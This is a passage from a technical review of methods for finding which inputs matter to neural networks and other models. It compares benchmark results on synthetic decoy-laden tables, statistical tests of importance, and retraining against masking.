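The table gives the percentage of relevant inputs that each method placed among its top p, where p is the number of relevant inputs, averaged over all table sizes. The last row gives the expected score of a random ranking. It is fairly high because the average includes the smallest tables, which have no decoys, so any ranking scores 100% on them.

| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM |
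|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 |
| TreeSHAP | 100.0 | 40.2 | 81.7 | 78.3 |
| mRMR | 100.0 | 11.4 | 81.7 | 74.7 |
| Mutual information | 92.6 | 18.2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| Relief | 40.2 | 72.7 | 37.1 | 43.9 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| CancelOut (sigmoid) | 34.1 | 60.6 | 37.5 | 55.8 |
| CancelOut (gates add up to 1) | 26.5 | 31.8 | 24.6 | 40.3 |
| Saliency maps | 31.8 | 57.6 | 34.6 | 53.9 |
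| DeepPINK | 21.2 | 34.1 | 21.2 | 48.3 |
| FSNet | 20.5 | 18.2 | 21.2 | 25.3 |
| Concrete autoencoder | 19.7 | 22.7 | 19.2 | 25.8 |
| Random ranking | 18.2 | 18.2 | 20.0 | 25.0 |

Random forests, TreeSHAP and mRMR ranked both relevant inputs in RING first, even among 2,048 inputs. Mutual information did so with up to 1,024 inputs. The networks did badly, and their AUROC was close to 0.5 with more than 32 inputs.

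The order of the methods was very different on XOR. In every table with up to 512 inputs, LassoNet ranked both relevant inputs first and had an AUROC above 0.9, but it found neither at 1,024 or 2,048 inputs. Most other methods got much worse from 128 inputs on. Mutual information scored exactly the same as a random ranking, as expected of a filter that examines inputs one at a time.

On RING+XOR, the random forest still found more than 80% of the relevant inputs in the largest table, while LassoNet did no better than random once there were 1,024 or more inputs. RING+XOR+SUM was difficult even without decoys, and no model reached an AUROC of 0.85. Networks more often found the XOR inputs, while forests and mRMR more often found the ring inputs. Most methods tended to find the two inputs that enter as a sum.

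FSNet and the concrete autoencoder, which both learn to pick a fixed number of inputs, scored close to the random baseline almost everywhere. FSNet passes only four chosen combinations of inputs to the rest of the network, and Passemiers and colleagues suspect that it may fail on XOR because this bottleneck loses the signal. Relief has trouble because it relies on distances between examples, and with 256 inputs, the distances within a class and between classes have almost the same distribution.

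### Why trees find the ring and miss the XOR

Both rules involve two inputs, but the ring can be detected from either one alone. About 46% of examples are positive when the first coordinate is 0.5, the middle of the square. The share rises to about 80% at a distance of 0.235 from the middle and is zero within 0.03 of the edge. Each input has zero correlation with the target because the pattern is symmetrical, but a method that can detect curved relationships can still find the connection.

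At each step, a decision tree splits the examples on the single input that best separates the classes. Any sensible split on a ring coordinate makes the two groups purer, so the tree finds the coordinate. Splitting on an XOR input brings no immediate gain, so the tree instead splits on one of the hundreds of decoys, some of which will separate the classes slightly by chance.

A tree can represent XOR perfectly with three splits, one on the first input and then one on the second input in each half. The standard algorithm has difficulty growing this tree because it does not look ahead when choosing a split. Looking one split ahead would reveal the first split's value.

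### When the network has learned nothing

Passemiers and colleagues concluded that neural-network methods for selecting inputs, and attribution methods for interpreting networks, are still "far from being reliable" when a few inputs with nonlinear effects are mixed with many noise inputs. This is well supported as advice about the whole procedure. Someone who trains a standard network on 1,000 examples with hundreds of inputs and then uses an attribution method to find the relevant inputs will probably get a poor list.

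The conclusion is weaker as a judgement on the attribution methods themselves. On RING, networks with more than 32 inputs had an AUROC close to 0.5, so they had not learned the rule. An attribution method could have recovered the ring inputs from these networks only by luck. If a network had used a decoy to memorise its training examples, a high score for that decoy would have been correct.

In a separate experiment, Passemiers and colleagues removed the relevant inputs and trained without early stopping. The standard network needed only 64 decoys to memorise the labels of the 1,000 examples. With 64 inputs, it has 1,329 weights, more than one for each example. LassoNet did not memorise the labels even with 2,048 decoys, probably because it checks each stage of its selection against held-out data.

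Passemiers and colleagues had made this point themselves in the 2023 version of the paper. They wrote that a model that learns from chance correlations depends on irrelevant inputs, so a selection method built on that model will necessarily rank those inputs highly.

Looking at the ranking and the AUROC together helps to tell where the failure lies.

| AUROC on new examples | Ranking of relevant inputs | Likely explanation | Example |
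|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0.5 | Poor | The network did not learn the rule | Networks on RING with more than 32 inputs |
| Well above 0.5 | Poor | The method misread the network, or the network predicts from other inputs | LassoNet on DAG |
| Well above 0.5 | Good | The network learned the rule and the method found its inputs | LassoNet on XOR with up to 512 inputs |

If the decoys are independent of everything else, as in RING and XOR, a network can predict new examples only from relevant inputs. The second row of the table can then only mean that the attribution method is wrong to rank decoys above all the relevant inputs. When there are several relevant inputs, a good AUROC is weaker evidence because the network may not use all of them. A network could reach a good AUROC on RING+XOR by learning only the XOR part, and low scores for the ring inputs would then be correct.

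The benchmark's results suggest that learning was the main obstacle. The ten attribution methods work in different ways, but their scores were almost the same, between 29.5% and 34.1% on RING and between 55.3% and 57.6% on XOR. One would expect this if the scores were limited by what the network had learned and the methods were about equally good at detecting it. The average on XOR is also close to 54.5%, the score a method would get by ranking both relevant inputs first in every table with up to 64 inputs and finding neither in the larger tables.

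Poorly chosen training settings don't seem to be the reason. For tables with 128 and 2,048 inputs, an automatic search ran for 12 hours per dataset to tune the number of layers, the learning rate, the penalties and other settings. The resulting AUROCs were still very low, for example 0.570 on RING and 0.576 on XOR.

Comparing two scores for the same model can expose a failure of attribution. On XOR, the random forest's built-in score found 54.5% of the relevant inputs on average, and TreeSHAP found 40.2%. Both methods used the same forests, so the difference cannot come from what the forests learned.

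### Good predictions without the causes

The results on the causal graph need a different explanation. The table shows the share of the seven causes that each predictive model placed in its top seven.

| Model | AUROC | Causes in the top seven |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.754 | 21.4% |
| LassoNet | 0.719 | 14.3% |
| DeepPINK | 0.704 | 14.3% |
| CancelOut (sigmoid) | 0.581 | 16.7% |
| CancelOut (gates add up to 1) | 0.517 | 9.5% |
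| Concrete autoencoder | 0.501 | 2.4% |
| FSNet | 0.464 | 0.0% |

The low AUROC of the last three models is enough to explain their poor ranking. LassoNet and DeepPINK did learn to predict, but on average each found only one of the seven causes. TreeSHAP did best of the 20 methods, ranking two of the seven causes in its top seven and three in its top 14.

These models are trained to predict the target, and nothing in their training favours causes over other predictive inputs. An input that shares a cause with the target can predict it as well as a true cause does, or better if the true cause acts through a long chain of other variables. If a network relies on such an input, an attribution method that reports it may be correct about the network. The low scores show that ranking inputs by predictive value is a poor way to find causes, but they don't show whether the methods correctly identified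 the inputs the models use.

The scores were still low when Passemiers and colleagues counted all 81 causal and correlated inputs as relevant. TreeSHAP ranked about 11 of them (13.4%) in its top 81. Many of the 81 are only loosely related to the target, and a model may need just a few of them.

### Networks that do find XOR inputs

In the XOR tests with 1,024 and 2,048 inputs, the data contained enough information to identify the right pair of inputs, but the networks had no way to find it by gradual training. A table with 2,048 inputs has about 2.1 million pairs. Someone who knew that the rule was an XOR of two inputs, each split at 0.5, could check every pair against the 1,000 labels, and only the right pair would match them all.

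*Feature Selection Based on a Sparse Neural Network Layer with Normalizing Constraints* (Bugata and Drotár, 2020) tested another network design on an XOR of two inputs among 500, with only 200 examples. The method ranked the two relevant inputs first, although all inputs were 0 or 1, so the network did not have to learn where to split them. Relief got half the possible score, and mRMR found neither input, even with 5,000 examples.

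The method places a selection layer of 15 units in front of a small network. Each unit computes a weighted sum of all the inputs, which have a variance of 1, and training pushes it towards two conditions:

- the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1;
- the variance of its output is at least 1.

Unless two inputs are perfectly correlated, a unit can meet both conditions only if one input has a weight of 1 or −1 and all the others have a weight of zero. If two uncorrelated inputs each had a weight of 0.5, for example, the variance of the unit's output would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

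Bugata and Drotár also tested three other kinds of target with 200 examples. Their method averaged 0.95 out of 1 over the four datasets, against 0.62 for Relief, although Relief did better on one of them. Only XOR needed its own range of penalties, so a user who did not know the rule might not have found settings that worked. Still, the result shows that some networks can find the relevant inputs even when decoys outnumber examples.

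### A selection layer for a finished network

Methods such as LassoNet need a network trained in a particular way, but Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci (2026), in *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, presented a layer that can be added after training. The layer multiplies each input by its own weight, which starts at 1, so at first the network behaves as before. The network's original weights are then frozen, and training adjusts only the new ones, which cannot become negative, with a penalty that pulls them towards zero. At the end, an input with a weight of zero counts as irrelevant, and a larger weight means a more important input. Removing the layer restores the original network.

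In one test, the target was the XOR of two binary inputs out of 50, with 500 examples. The original network scored 0.999 on every measure of prediction. The new layer ranked the two relevant inputs highest in all 11 runs, as did the other attribution methods, including integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. This is useful evidence about the 2024 benchmark, because several attribution methods that did very poorly there made no mistakes here once the network had learned the rule.

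The second dataset, SynthA, had 3,000 examples and 100 inputs, 30 of which were informative. Suwa and colleagues also trained a network with the same kind of layer built in from the start.

| Method on SynthA | Informative inputs among the top 30 | Overlap of the top 30 between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Layer trained with the network | 100% | 1.000 |
| Other attribution methods | 96–99% | 0.855–0.976 |
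| Layer added afterwards | 90.6% | 0.759 |

The overlap is the number of inputs that two runs both selected, divided by the number that at least one selected. The added layer was the least accurate and least stable method in this test. The other attribution methods were applied to the same trained network and found more of the informative inputs, so the shortfall came from the layer, not the network.

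Suwa and colleagues also tested the rankings without the true list, by setting the highest-ranked inputs to zero in the original network and measuring its accuracy. Accuracy fell significantly when they zeroed the top 2 inputs on XOR or the top 30 on SynthA, and it fell by a similar amount for all the methods. This test therefore did not show which ranking was weaker, although comparison with the true list did.

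The added layer can also improve predictions, and on SynthA the network did better with it than without it. This is useful, but it makes the weights harder to interpret. Suppose a network has learned to use a decoy that makes its predictions worse. Training the layer can lower the error by setting the decoy's weight to zero, which makes the decoy look irrelevant even though the original network uses it. The weights therefore show which inputs give the frozen network its best predictions, and these may differ from the inputs it was using before the layer was added.

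### Scoring a selection by the accuracy it allows

The tests so far compare a method's choice with the experimenter's list. Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, took another approach. They added artificial columns to 12 real datasets, let each method choose as many inputs as the dataset originally had, and trained a new network on the chosen inputs. A method's score is how well that network predicts. They added three kinds of column:

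- *random* columns contain pure noise;
- *corrupted* columns are copies of original inputs with noise added;
- *second-order* columns are products of two original inputs.

In the harder tests, the added columns made up 75% of all columns. Cherepanova and colleagues ranked the methods on each dataset by the new network's performance. The table shows some methods' average ranks for an ordinary network. An average of 1 would mean the method had the best result on all 12 datasets.

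| Selection method | Random | Corrupted | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 7.41 | 7.58 | 4.92 |
| Testing inputs one at a time | 2.50 | 7.50 | 7.25 |
| LassoNet | 4.75 | 4.33 | 4.83 |
| Random forest | 2.91 | 4.92 | 5.08 |
| XGBoost | 2.08 | 2.58 | 5.00 |
| Deep Lasso | 2.33 | 1.42 | 2.17 |

XGBoost is a program that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Deep Lasso is the team's own method. While the network trains, it measures how much the prediction error on each example would change if an input changed slightly, and it combines these gradients into one number per input:

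penalty = Σ_j √(g₁ⱼ² + g₂ⱼ² + … + gₙⱼ²)

Here gᵢⱼ is the gradient of the error for example i with respect to input j. The square root makes the penalty act on each input as a whole, so training tends to make the network insensitive to some inputs on all examples instead of slightly less sensitive to every input. After training, each input's term in the penalty serves as its importance score.

Random columns were easy to reject, and a simple test of each input's linear relationship with the target did almost as well as the best methods. On corrupted columns, the same test did about as badly as no selection at all. A noisy copy of a strong input can correlate with the target better than a weaker original does, so a test that scores each column separately may select many copies. Benchmarks that use only random decoys, as most of those described so far do, therefore leave out much of what makes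 real data difficult.

Many of the differences behind the average ranks were small. On a dataset about forest cover, for example, nearly all the selections from tables with 75% random columns led to accuracies between 96.6% and 97.0%. A few selections failed severely. On one image dataset with 75% second-order columns, the network's accuracy was 95.2% with no selection and 45.9% with the inputs that XGBoost chose.

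Passemiers and colleagues also scored selections by accuracy on 11 real datasets, but they trained a random forest, instead of a network, on the selected inputs. Random forests had the best average rank as selectors, 6.3, followed by LassoNet with 7.2. Scoring the selections with a forest may have favoured inputs that suit forests. mRMR, which had done so well on the ring, was among the worst, with an average rank of 14.4. On Madelon, the artificial dataset from the 2003 competition in which no input is informative by itself, random forests scored 0.965, LassoNet 0.950 and saliency maps 0.613. The score combines the AUROC with a similar measure.

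### Why a product of relevant inputs is not a decoy

An experimenter could score each method by counting how many random columns it kept. This does not work for second-order columns, because the product of two relevant inputs depends on both and may be more useful than either.

In an XOR task, the two relevant inputs can be coded as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. If their product is included as another input, it is −1 when they differ and +1 when they are the same, so it determines the target by itself and is redundant rather than irrelevant. A method that selects only the product has zero recall because it discards both relevant inputs, yet a network trained on the product alone could predict the target perfectly. So could a linear model, which could not learn the target from the two original inputs.

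Such products do seem to help networks on real datasets. When added columns made up half of a table of eye-movement data, an ordinary network without feature selection reached 53.8% accuracy if those columns were random and 63.1% if they were products. With the best selection method for each table, accuracy was 59.0% and 64.8%. Cherepanova and colleagues therefore argued that choosing products over the original inputs may not be a mistake, and that selections from such tables should be judged by how well a network predicts with them.

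A method can do well by this standard with a list that is mostly copies and products. The score also depends on which network makes the predictions. When half the columns were random, Deep Lasso tied for first place with an ordinary network as the final model, but was clearly behind random forest and XGBoost with a transformer.

### Newer networks for tables

That transformer, the FT-Transformer, is a network for tabular data that uses attention, which computes how strongly to weigh each input in each example. Cherepanova and colleagues tested it on tables with increasing numbers of random columns and found it about as robust as XGBoost, while an ordinary network lost more accuracy. They suggested that attention may filter out uninformative inputs. But the filtering was incomplete. On a dataset about gestures in which half the columns were random, the transformer's accuracy was 50.0% with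 all the inputs and 59.1% with the inputs that a random forest selected.

Suwa and colleagues also tested which inputs TabPFN relies on. Hu and Ghelichi had found that its predictions stayed accurate when they added random inputs. On SynthA, both the added selection layer and Kernel SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values, placed 29 of the 30 informative inputs in the top 30. This is a good result, but almost a third of the inputs in SynthA are informative, compared with only one in 1,024 in the largest RING and XOR tables.

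## Comparing networks trained with and without an input

In practice, an experimenter can estimate the lost predictiveness defined earlier by training networks with and without an input and comparing their accuracy.

A network trained on only some of the available inputs is a *subset model*. The experiment has four steps:

1. Choose the subsets of inputs to compare.
2. Train several networks on each subset, with the same design and settings but different random starting weights.
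3. Measure each network's accuracy on examples not used in training.
4. Average the accuracies for each subset, and compare the differences between subsets with the variation between networks.

The number of networks to train depends mainly on which subsets of the inputs are tested. Fifteen inputs have 32,767 subsets with at least one input, so training ten networks on each would require 327,670 networks. Leaving out one input at a time requires only 16 subsets, including the full set, and 160 networks. *Backward elimination* falls in between. It tries removing each input in turn, permanently drops the one whose absence does the least harm, then repeats this with the rest. With 15 inputs, this requires about 120 subsets and 1,200 networks.

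Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa, in *Influence of Weight-Decay Training in Input Selection Methods* (2000), trained networks on subsets of the inputs to judge 16 methods of ranking inputs. They took seven real classification problems and added one column of random numbers to each. They applied each method to ten trained networks and averaged its scores to rank the inputs. They then removed inputs one by one in the order of the ranking and trained at least ten new networks on each remaining subset. They judged each method by the accuracy of its best subset. If a t-test could not distinguish two subsets, they preferred the smaller one.

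The best and worst of the 16 methods both used masking, so a method's details can matter as much as its general principle. Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa did not report where the random column ranked, so their results show which rankings were useful for prediction but not which ones placed a known irrelevant input low.

### How much of a difference is noise

Suppose networks trained with an input are 0.8 percentage points more accurate on average than networks trained without it. There are ten networks of each kind, and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The standard error of the difference is

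√(1.0²/10 + 1.0²/10) ≈ 0.45 points

The difference is therefore about 1.8 standard errors. If the input made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear in about 9% of such experiments. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.7 points, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the input helps. The experimenter would need about 25 networks per subset for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.8 points at the usual 5% significance level.

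Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa compared networks trained on two subsets of inputs from one dataset. Average accuracy was 71.6% with 24 inputs (standard error 0.7) and 70.8% with 22 inputs (standard error 0.9). The difference of 0.8 points is smaller than its standard error of about 1.1 points, so they treated the two subsets as equal and preferred the one with 22 inputs.

Ten networks per subset can be far too few. On heart-disease data, some averages had a standard error of 3 points. If those averages came from ten networks, the standard deviation across networks was about 9.5 points, and measuring a difference as precisely as in the example above would take about 900 networks per subset. On credit data, many averages had a standard error that rounded to zero.

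Different starting weights account for only part of the uncertainty. A different training set might make a different subset of inputs look best, and an accuracy of 80% measured on 1,000 test examples has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Some of this error cancels when all the networks are tested on the same examples. With simulated data, the experimenter can avoid depending on particular training and test sets by drawing new ones for every run.

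Testing many inputs also produces false alarms. If an experimenter tests 20 irrelevant inputs at the 5% level, on average one of them will look useful. Picking the subset of inputs with the highest test accuracy has a similar effect, because some of its lead is probably due to luck. A fresh test set gives a fairer estimate of the subset's accuracy.

### The case for retraining

Training so many networks takes a lot of computation, and most researchers have looked for ways to avoid it. Romero and Sopena (2008), in *Performing Feature Selection With Multilayer Perceptrons*, reviewed more than 60 papers on selecting inputs for neural networks. Only seven of the methods they found retrained the network with each candidate input removed or added before judging that input. They also noticed that selecting inputs rarely improved accuracy in this literature, and suspected that this was connected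 to how few methods retrained the network.

Romero and Sopena concluded that we can't expect to find out which inputs are irrelevant from a network trained with them. Irrelevant inputs make the network more flexible, so it can fit the training examples more closely while predicting new ones badly. When we score its inputs, we assume that it is a good model, which is doubtful if some of them are irrelevant. The irrelevant inputs may also interact with the others in complicated ways inside the network. The remedy, they concluded, is to retrain the network without the irrelevant inputs.

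They tested this with backward elimination on the *two spirals* problem, in which the target is which of two interlocking spirals a point belongs to. They added 13 columns to the two coordinates of the 582 points: five simple combinations of the coordinates (such as their squares and their sum), noisy versions of those five, and three columns of pure noise. One version of the procedure retrained the network each time it tried removing an input. The other removed the input from the already trained network and measured the error immediately. They trained 100 networks at each training step, on different divisions of the data, so the full procedure took about 12,000 networks with retraining and 1,400 without.

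The accuracies come from an earlier paper by Romero and Sopena, *An Experimental Study of Several Decision Issues for Feature Selection*, which also covered three real datasets. The table shows each version's best result and the number of inputs it kept.

| Dataset | Inputs | With retraining | Without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spirals | 15 | 99.89% (3 inputs) | 92.30% (6 inputs) |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 93.90% (3 inputs) | 92.13% (3 inputs) |
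| Ionosphere | 33 | 93.61% (5 inputs) | 92.77% (5 inputs) |
| Sonar | 60 | 89.73% (14 inputs) | 87.41% (57 inputs) |

On the spirals, the network trained on all 15 inputs fitted the training examples perfectly, and removing any input caused large errors. The network did not seem to rely more on the clean inputs than on the noisy ones, so the version without retraining removed inputs almost at random. Its scores may well have been correct for this network, which did use the noisy inputs, but they were a poor guide to which inputs a better network would need.

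The real datasets give weaker support. The hepatitis data cover 155 patients, so the 1.8-point gap amounts to about three patients. Each figure is also the best test accuracy from any stage of the elimination, so all the figures are somewhat inflated.

Retraining isn't always necessary either. On an XOR problem with 300 points and 11 added columns, all versions of the procedure did equally well. Even on the spirals, no selected subset contained any of the three columns of pure noise, with or without retraining. The selections made without retraining were worse because they kept noisy versions of useful columns. These experiments therefore support retraining mainly for difficult problems with noisy, redundant inputs.

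The retrained networks also need to be tested on new examples. When Romero and Sopena measured the error on the training examples instead, accuracy on the spirals fell to 93.76% even with retraining. The network could fit the training examples almost perfectly whichever column was missing, so the training error could not distinguish the columns for the first nine or ten removals. Stopping training early to prevent memorisation mattered much less. Networks trained until they overfitted gave equally good selections, as long as the procedure compared them on held-out examples.

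### One network for many subsets

Training one network that can work with many different subsets of the inputs takes less computation than training a separate network for each subset. *Feature Importance Ranking for Deep Learning* (Wojtas and Chen, 2020) uses such a network, the *operator*, together with a second network, the *selector*. The operator predicts the target from a subset of the inputs, with the others set to zero. It also receives a list of which inputs are present, so it can distinguish a missing input from one whose value is zero. The selector receives only this list and learns to predict the operator's error.

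The user decides how many inputs to keep, and training begins with random subsets of that size. Training then alternates between the two networks. The selector learns from the operator's errors on recent subsets. The training program uses the selector's gradients to find a subset with a low predicted error, makes random variations of it, and trains the operator on these and on new random subsets. At the end, the program also uses the selector's gradients to rank the chosen inputs.

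The operator's error on a subset of inputs approximates the error of a network trained on that subset alone. The approximation can be poor because the operator uses the same weights for every subset. But the operator has learned to predict with inputs missing, unlike a network whose inputs are masked only after training.

Wojtas and Chen tried the method on three simulated problems, each with ten inputs and 512 training examples. The first was a version of XOR with four classes and three relevant inputs. The second had a numerical target that depended on four inputs through a sine, an exponential and other functions. In the third, the class depended on the distance from the origin, measured over four of the inputs. The method kept five inputs in each run, and they included all the relevant ones in all five runs on each problem. A random choice of five would include all the relevant inputs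 8.3% of the time on the first problem and 2.4% on the other two.

A random forest also found every relevant input in every run, so the tests weren't hard enough to show an advantage over trees in finding inputs. They do show an advantage over adding inputs one at a time, which failed on the XOR problem even though it retrained a network at each step. A random subset of five inputs, by contrast, may contain all three XOR inputs at once. But with hundreds of irrelevant inputs, random subsets would rarely contain the right combination, and the selector would have little to learn from at first.

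### Correcting the weights instead of retraining

If only one input is missing, the retrained network may not need to differ much from the original. Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* to replace retraining with a single calculation. "Lazy" refers to *lazy training*, in which the weights move so little that the output changes almost linearly with them.

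The method first trains a network h on all the inputs. To test input j, it replaces that input by its average in every example and finds the change in the weights, w, that minimises

average of (yᵢ − h(x̃ᵢ) − w · gᵢ)² + λ|w|²

- *x̃ᵢ* is example i with input j replaced by its average.
- *yᵢ − h(x̃ᵢ)* is the error of the original network on that example.
- *gᵢ* lists how fast the output changes with each weight, so w · gᵢ is approximately the effect of the weight change on the output.
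- *λ* sets a penalty that keeps the weight change small.

This is a linear regression with a penalty, and a computer can find its one best solution quickly. The method adds w to the network's weights, a correction that distinguishes it from plain masking. It then measures how much worse the corrected network predicts held-out examples than the original does.

Gao and colleagues proved that, for wide networks and under certain conditions, the error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. They tested it on 100 simulated datasets of 1,000 examples each, using the four-input problem from Williamson and colleagues described earlier, where the true importance of each input is known. Both the lazy estimate and full retraining had little bias, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The lazy estimate took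 0.6 seconds on average, and full retraining took 7.5 seconds.

The method depends on starting from a trained network. When Gao and colleagues applied the same linear step to random starting weights, the estimates were much less accurate and varied more. Narrow networks also gave less reliable confidence intervals. For other network designs, Gao and colleagues suggested briefly continuing ordinary training from the trained weights. On images of handwritten digits, one more training step gave almost the same accuracy as full retraining and was five times as fast.

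Their theory covers squared error, which suits numerical targets. In July 2026, Singh and colleagues extended it to yes-or-no targets by replacing the linear regression with a penalised logistic regression, which a computer solves in steps. They also proved that the approximation error becomes negligible compared with 1/√n as the sample size n grows. Random sampling itself causes an error of about 1/√n, so an approximation error of that size would distort confidence intervals.

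The proof relies on an assumption about the trained network's gradients that Singh and colleagues checked in simulations but could not prove. Their informal argument for this assumption depends on the network having a very large number of weights. But the theory also requires the number of weights to grow more slowly than √n / log n, so it is unclear how well the guarantee applies to networks of the size people normally use.

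### Masking with a significance test

*AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026) adds a statistical test to masking, without changing the network's weights. It replaces an input with its average or, if the input is categorical, with the most common value other than the true one. For each test example, it subtracts the network's error with the true value from the error with the replacement. A positive difference means the true value reduced the error.

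They then count the positive results. If the true value helps no more often than it hurts, at most about half of the results should be positive. With 100 test examples, 59 or more positive results would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the input would count as significant. This *sign test* needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed, and the median of the differences measures the input's importance.

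The simulation had 19 inputs, 12 of them relevant. The target combined linear terms, products of inputs, a square, a sine and an exponential. Giesecke and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden units on a million examples, tested it on another 500,000, and repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows the results at the 5% level for AICO and two alternatives. *Deep knockoffs* are artificial inputs, like those in DeepPINK, generated by a separate neural network trained to imitate the real inputs.

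| Method | Relevant inputs found, out of 120 | Other inputs selected, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| AICO | 120 | 0 |
| Retraining without each input | 120 | 2 |
| Deep knockoffs | 115 | 8 |

On average, a test at the 5% level would select three or four of the 70 other inputs by chance, so AICO and retraining both did well. AICO was more than a thousand times faster than the next-fastest significance test, and retraining was slower than both. AICO still found all the relevant inputs with only 500 test examples.

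However, the conditions were very favourable, because the network explained more than 99% of the variance in the target. It had clearly learned the rule, so testing which inputs it used was also a good way to test which inputs were relevant to the target. Many networks in the benchmark by Passemiers and colleagues had learned nothing, and AICO could not have recovered the rule from them.

Because the test depends on the median, it can also miss an input that matters in fewer than half of the examples. In the ANDOR dataset described earlier, the target is 1 if X1 and X2 are both 1 or if X3 and X4 are both 1. Changing X1 changes the target only when X2 is 1 and X3 and X4 are not both 1, which happens in three cases out of eight. If a network computed this rule perfectly, masking X1 would make no difference in most examples, so X1 would not be significant in the sign test. The same is true of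 the other three relevant inputs. Averaging the differences instead of counting them would detect all four.

AICO also tests whether an input improves the network's predictions, which is slightly different from whether the network uses it. Like the selection layer of Suwa and colleagues, it can therefore miss a decoy that the network uses if the decoy makes the predictions worse.

### How many examples retraining needs

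A loss of accuracy is a rather noisy measure. Zheng and Raskutti (2025), in *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency*, compared retraining with the *generalized covariance measure* (GCM), which works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict the input from all the other inputs, and record its errors.
2. Train a second model to predict the target from the same other inputs, and record its errors.
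3. Multiply the two errors for each example and average the products.

If the input adds nothing to what the others reveal about the target, the average should be close to zero.

The two methods measure importance on different scales, so Zheng and Raskutti divided the standard deviation of each measure by its average value. The square of the ratio between these two figures shows how many times as many examples retraining needs to be equally reliable. Suppose the target is a weighted sum of two inputs plus noise, the inputs have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and s is the variance of the noise divided by the square of the tested input's weight. With large samples, retraining then needs

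(4s + 2(1 − ρ²)) / (s + 2(1 − ρ²))

times as many examples. If s = 1 and the inputs are independent, this is 6/3, or twice as many. If their correlation is 0.9, it is about 3.2 times as many. The figure never exceeds four, and it comes closest to four for weak inputs in noisy data.

However, GCM can completely miss an important input. If the target is the square of an input that is equally likely to be positive or negative, the positive and negative products cancel and average to zero. GCM fails on XOR for the same reason. With the inputs and target coded as −1 and +1, neither model in the first two steps can do better than guess zero, and the products average to zero even though both inputs are essential. Retraining would easily detect either input if the full network had learned the rule.

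One set of simulations used decision trees and 1,000 examples, with 8 relevant inputs out of 20. GCM found more of the relevant inputs than retraining when the target was a sum of separate nonlinear effects, but it missed those that entered through a square or a cosine, as the theory predicts. All the methods found few relevant inputs when the target depended on products of inputs. In another set, which included neural networks, Zheng and Raskutti added an input that was correlated with a relevant one but did not affect the target. GCM always found the relevant input, while retraining was more sensitive to the correlation and made more false discoveries.

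They also proved that, with large samples, the lazy estimate has the same variance as full retraining, and the masking estimate has at least as much. Masking saves time but may therefore give noisier scores. When inputs are correlated, it also estimates a different quantity from full retraining.

### When retraining and masking disagree

Gao and colleagues calculated this difference for a target equal to 1.5 X1 + 1.2 X2 + X3 plus noise. Three other inputs have no effect on the target, and all six inputs have a variance of 1. The inputs are independent, except that X1 and X2 have a correlation of ρ.

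If ρ is 0.9, a network retrained without X1 can partly compensate by increasing its weight on X2 from 1.2 to 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.55. It loses only the 19% of the variance in X1 that X2 cannot predict, so its mean squared error rises by 1.5² × 0.19, or 0.43. A masked network keeps its weight of 1.2 on X2 and loses X1's whole contribution, so its error rises by 1.5², or 2.25.

| Input | Rise in error after retraining | Rise in error after masking |
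|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.43 | 2.25 |
| X2 | 0.27 | 1.44 |
| X3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X4, X5 and X6 | 0 | 0 |

X3 is the most important input according to retraining and the least important of the three relevant inputs according to masking. In the simulations, the gap between the masking and lazy estimates grew with the correlation, as the theory predicts.

Giesecke and colleagues found a similar reversal in their 19-input problem, where one relevant input had a correlation of 0.85 with another. AICO ranked it second of the 12 relevant inputs, but retraining ranked it fifth. Permutation, which also leaves the trained network unchanged, ranked it second as well, so AICO's use of a median cannot explain the difference.

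When one input is an exact copy of another, the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose two inputs, a and b, always equal a target with a variance of 1. Many different networks then predict the target perfectly. The table shows how much replacing a and b with their average, zero, increases the squared error.

| Output of the trained network | Mask a | Mask b | Mask both |
|---|---|---|---|
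| a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (a + b) / 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2a − b | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| *Retraining without the input or inputs* | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Retraining shows that either input can be removed, but not both, whichever network one starts from. Masking correctly gives a different result for each network, because the networks depend on the inputs in different ways. AICO's results were consistent with this when Giesecke and colleagues made an input with no part in the rule identical to a relevant one. Both inputs tested as significant, whereas removing just one of them and retraining would not reduce performance.

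The third network also shows why large masking scores should be interpreted carefully. Masking a raises the error to 4, although a network that always output zero would have an error of only 1. During training a and b were always equal, so the data did not determine what the network should do when they differ, as they do when a is masked. Similarly, masking the Fahrenheit temperature in a hospital network could combine the Celsius temperature of a patient with a high fever with the average Fahrenheit temperature, which no real patient could have.

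Giesecke and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest taking the replacement value from examples with similar other inputs. This keeps the masked examples realistic but changes what the score measures. If b is an exact copy of a, examples with a similar b also have a similar a, so the replacement hardly differs from the true value and the score falls towards zero. Realistic masking therefore gives a result closer to that of retraining.

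The opposite disagreement, in which accuracy falls when a network is retrained without an input but not when the input is masked, should be less common. If the original network's output never changes with the input, a network without that input can be equally accurate. A retrained network that does clearly worse has probably just trained badly, and more runs from different starting weights should reveal this.

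A hospital that wants to stop recording Celsius temperatures and train a new network should therefore use the retraining result, which would show that the Fahrenheit column is enough. If the Celsius thermometer breaks while the old network is in use, the masking result matters more, because the network cannot switch to Fahrenheit without retraining.

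## Which relevant inputs a trained network uses

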